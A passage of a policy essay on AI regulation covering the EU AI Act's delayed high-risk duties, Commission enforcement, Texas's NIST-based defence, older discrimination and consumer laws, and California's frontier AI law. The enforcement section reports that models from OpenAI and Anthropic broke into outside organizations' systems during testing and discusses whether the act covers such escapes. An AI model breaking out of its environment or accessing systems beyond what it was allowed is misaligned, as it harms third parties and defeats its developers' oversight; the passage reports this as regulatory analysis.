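The postponed duties include detecting and correcting bias that could lead to illegal discrimination. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), a related duty also starts in December 2027. It requires certain organizations to assess a high-risk system's effect on fundamental rights before using it.

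For some products the delay will last much longer than 16 months. If a company puts a hiring tool on the market before the new date, it can generally keep selling that model without meeting the high-risk duties until it significantly changes the design. This gives companies a reason to release products early and then avoid significant design changes.

Legislators blamed the delay on missing standards and slow national governments. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published only one of the standards. By March 2026, only eight of the 27 member states had told the Commission which authority would be their point of contact, as 高 reported in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (2026), an article in the Chinese business press.

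Missing standards can't be the whole explanation, because general-purpose models have no harmonised standards either, and the Commission hasn't asked for any. But the Commission had a finished code of practice to use in their place, and it could enforce the rules itself without waiting for 27 governments. The duties on general-purpose models also fall on far fewer companies than the duties on hiring software, which comes from a large number of firms across the continent.

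Critics disagree about what the delay achieved. Vera Lúcia Raposo, a legal scholar who thinks the act demands too much of high-risk systems, argued that the delay didn't address the underlying problem and only "bought (itself) more time" (Raposo, 2026, *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*). In the European Parliament, 423 members supported the amendment, 57 opposed it and 174 abstained (European Parliament, 2026, *AI Act*, press release).

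The EU drafters argued that the code could leave discrimination optional because other laws, including the rest of the AI Act, would deal with it better. The delay weakens that argument, because the most relevant part of the act, its duties for high-risk systems, now won't apply until December 2027. Until then, a model developer may decide that discrimination doesn't count as a systemic risk, and a company that builds a hiring tool on the model has no high-risk duties, though data protection and equality law still apply.

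The amendment did make some work on bias easier by letting developers of general-purpose models process sensitive data, such as people's ethnicity, where this is strictly necessary to find and correct serious bias. But the legislators specified that the permission creates no obligation to look for bias, so a regulator can't use the permission against a developer that never checks.

Rules on present harms did sometimes advance, though. The amendment that postponed the duties on hiring and credit also introduced the new ban on sexual images. A ban on one kind of product needs less preparation than a system of standards, inspectors and paperwork, and few politicians wanted to defend "nudifier" apps. Being in the same statute did little to secure the rules on either harm. Whether an authority was ready to enforce a rule and whether anyone powerful wanted it delayed seems to have mattered more.

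### What the Commission has enforced so far

The Commission gained its powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. According to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), it can demand documents, test models, order a company to reduce a risk, and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. In extreme cases it can have a model withdrawn from the market.

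It began using them three weeks later. Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, reported that more than 30 companies received requests for information. Developers of models with systemic risk had to answer extra questions about their duties to assess and reduce that risk, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, whose firm represents model developers in the EU.

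The main cases concern loss of control and cyberattacks. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face's systems during testing. Anthropic then disclosed that its models had gained access to three outside organizations, also during tests. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) recounts that the AI Office found the documents both companies volunteered insufficient and sent them formal requests. The requests covered outside evaluation and monitoring, and security, including whether models run in environments they can't break out of.

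In November, the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents there had been, how many had affected the EU, and what they had changed in response. On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations, which could open that month or in January. The Commission confirmed only that it was assessing the companies' replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). It has not found either company in breach or fined anyone.

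The act still gives loss of control more legal force than it would otherwise have. Police can investigate unauthorized access to a computer under older laws, but those laws give no regulator a general right to ask how a developer contains its models. Two years earlier, CDT Europe had considered "loss of control" too vague a concept for the code. In October 2026, the Commission's scientific advisers held a special meeting about such incidents, according to the European Commission's *AI scientific panel*.

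Copyright has benefited too, since the AI Office's first requests also covered compliance with copyright law (Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). Copyright infringement is a present harm, but the AI Act puts a specific copyright duty on model developers, which the AI Office could ask about. The Act's chapter on those developers has no such duty for discrimination, which is not among the reported topics of the requests.

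The AI Office seems to have enough staff to question companies but may have too few to check the answers. Before the new powers began, Pisonero Hernández reported in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* that 40 employees worked on AI safety, compared with the 100 that the code's drafters had wanted. In an open letter summarized by Uuk, campaigners and researchers complained that the most demanding duties still depend on companies' own declarations. They want the EU to be able to verify claims about evaluation results and computing power.

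### Does the act cover tests?

The companies may have a good defence, because both sets of incidents happened during tests and the AI Act exempts research, testing and development that take place before a product reaches the market. Barry Scannell, a partner at the Irish law firm William Fry, thinks the act clearly doesn't apply to such work. An unnamed Commission official answered that the Commission wouldn't regulate the testing itself, but that the act can apply once a model escapes and affects the EU market. Hugging Face has customers in the EU. 黃 (2026) reports both positions in a Taiwanese news article, *彭博：AI測試駭入外部 歐盟擬正式查兩家*.

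The Commission could also treat the incidents as evidence that the companies assessed their risks badly. That argument looks easier to make about a model already on sale than about an unreleased one. If it fails for unreleased models, the duty to assess loss of control will not fully cover them, even though some have already escaped.

The gap has little to do with combining risks in one law, since legislators wanted to protect research and could have put the same exemption in a dedicated EU law. But an exemption written with ordinary AI products in mind is poorly suited to loss of control. A biased hiring tool can't reject anyone until an employer uses it, whereas an AI agent can do damage while its developers are still testing it.

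### Defences for companies that follow NIST

NIST's documents are voluntary, but state legislatures can give them legal force. Texas did this for the Generative AI Profile through its Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, which took effect in January 2026. The act bans, among other things, developing or using AI with the intent to discriminate unlawfully.

Suppose the Texas attorney general accuses a company whose software screens job applicants. The software passes 60 of every 100 men and 42 of every 100 women. (The figures are invented.) The case would go roughly like this:

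1. The attorney general receives a complaint and demands information about the software, its data and its safeguards.
2. If the information points to a violation, the attorney general notifies the company, which has 60 days to fix the problem and confirm in writing that it has done so. If it does, the case ends there.
3. Otherwise the state has to prove that the company intended to discriminate. The gap between men and women isn't enough by itself.
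4. The company can defend itself by showing that it discovered the violation through an internal review and that it "substantially complies" with the latest version of NIST's profile or another recognised framework. It would produce its bias tests, the names of the people who reviewed them and a record of what they changed.
5. A court decides whether that amounts to substantial compliance, which the act doesn't define.

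The defence adds less than it seems to. A company that meant to discriminate is unlikely to have discovered this through an internal review, and one that didn't mean to has probably already won at the third step. The act also protects companies that find a violation through outside feedback or their own testing, even if they don't follow NIST guidance.

The profile's CBRN items would hardly matter in such a case. A threshold for weapons risk is irrelevant to how software treats women, and NIST lets organizations decide which actions apply to them. Even if the attorney general argued that substantial compliance means complying with the whole document, only 17 of the 212 actions are tagged with CBRN and not with bias, so the company could ignore those and still follow the other 195. The CBRN items also do little to protect a company against the rest of the Texas act. The closest ban covers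 AI made to encourage crime or physical harm, and it too requires intent.

If companies can use a framework only as a legal defence, a risk listed in it gains legal force only if some law already makes companies liable for that harm. Such laws exist for discrimination. For CBRN risk, the main candidate is negligence law, and Davis Wright Tremaine thought the profile might help a company defend itself against a negligence claim.

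The Texas defence also depends on future NIST revisions, because the legislature tied it to the most recent version of the profile. If the federal government had NIST remove an entry, as it ordered for parts of the 2023 framework, companies in Texas could qualify for the defence without addressing that entry, and the Texas legislature would not have to vote on the change.

Colorado's version would have mattered more because the state's 2024 AI act also covered accidental discrimination, which is more likely than the intentional kind. The act required companies to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination by AI, intentional or not, in important decisions such as hiring and lending. A company had a defence if it found and fixed a violation and otherwise complied with NIST's 2023 framework or an equivalent. Following the framework could therefore have protected a company that discriminated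 by accident.

Nobody got to use the defence, because the act never took effect. In August 2025, the legislature postponed it from February to June 2026, and in May 2026 replaced it with a narrower law on automated decisions, due to start in January 2027. The new law appears to have dropped both the NIST defence and the duty of care. No reported judgment seems to have tested the Texas defence either, so the argument that laws can use NIST's documents for enforcement is still largely theoretical.

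### Cases that needed no list

Applicants turned down by the software in the Texas example couldn't sue under the Texas act, which only the attorney general can enforce. They could sue under federal employment law, where an employer can be liable for a practice that disadvantages one group, even unintentionally. Women passed at 70 percent of the men's rate, and a long-standing rule of thumb treats anything below 80 percent as a warning sign.

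The employer would then have to show that the software's criteria were related to the job and necessary for the business. Even if it succeeded, the applicants could win by identifying a less discriminatory alternative that the employer had refused to adopt. Following NIST is no defence under this law. The employer's bias tests could help it by showing that it had looked for better alternatives, or help the applicants by showing that it knew about the gap and did nothing.

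Courts have applied older laws to AI without relying on any risk list. In 2020, the Court of Appeal in England ruled against South Wales Police over its use of live facial recognition. The Equality Act 2010 requires public bodies to consider how their work affects different groups, and the court held that the police had breached this duty because they had never taken reasonable steps to find out whether the software was biased by race or sex. The ruling did not require proof that the software was biased. A general equality law thus produced something very close to the duty to test for bias that people want from an AI list, although only for public bodies.

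The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, already partly covered credit scoring, one of the uses for which the EU postponed its new duties. In a 2023 case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency, the EU's highest court ruled that producing an automated credit score counts as an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on the score when deciding on a loan. The GDPR restricts such decisions and, where it permits them, generally entitles people to have a human review the result.

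In 2024, a tribunal in British Columbia held Air Canada liable for a false statement by its chatbot, a risk that NIST calls confabulation. The chatbot had misinformed a passenger about discounts for bereaved travellers. The airline argued that it wasn't responsible for what the chatbot told him, but the tribunal treated the answer like any other careless statement on the company's website and awarded him about C$650 in damages.

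Consumer law has produced stronger remedies. In a 2023 settlement with the US Federal Trade Commission, the pharmacy chain Rite Aid agreed to a five-year ban on using facial recognition for security. The commission had alleged that the company failed to prevent its system from wrongly identifying customers as shoplifters, and that these errors were more common in mostly Black and Asian neighbourhoods.

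Combined lists have done little to make today's protections against present harms enforceable. Those protections come mainly from laws on equality, privacy and consumer rights, most of them written before anyone drew up a list of AI risks. The exceptions are specific rules in the AI Act, such as its bans, which have force because legislators wrote them as direct duties.

Older laws have weaknesses that a list could help to fix. Someone rejected by a hiring tool may never learn that software made the decision, let alone how it treated other applicants. The AI Act's high-risk duties are meant to make companies look for bias and keep records before anyone complains, which would also give a later claimant some evidence. Enforcement of older laws can also change with politics. In April 2025, President Trump told federal agencies to give low priority to cases about unintended discrimination, although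 private plaintiffs can still bring them. Removing discrimination from a list therefore does more damage in some places and years than in others.

### Where catastrophic risks get their force

Duties that apply before any harm occurs matter more for catastrophic risks than for smaller ones. A court can order compensation for a passenger who got a wrong answer about a fare, but no company could pay the damages for an attack that killed a million people, and the victims' families might never be able to prove that a model had helped. A ruling would also come too late to prevent the harm.

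The AI Act provides such duties, and loss of control is the clearest case so far of a catastrophic risk gaining a legal basis for enforcement through a combined law. The act first set a general duty on systemic risk, and the code then added detail by making loss of control a compulsory entry on its list of risks. It is hard to tell how much the list contributed, since the Commission could have asked about escaped models under the general duty alone. NIST's profile has so far not given CBRN risk a comparable basis for enforcement.

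A risk can gain legal force through a dedicated law as well as a combined one. In 2025, California passed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which addresses catastrophic risk. It covers dangers that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. These dangers can come from weapons, from cyberattacks and other serious crimes that models commit without meaningful human oversight, or from models that evade their developers' control. The largest developers have to publish a safety framework and follow it.

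California's dedicated law has the lower penalty, at most $1 million per violation. Under the EU's combined law, a developer with €10 billion in turnover could be fined €300 million. But the California law fits the danger better in one respect, because it requires large developers to send state officials summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally, including unreleased ones. The European Commission may have to argue in court that it can ask about such models.
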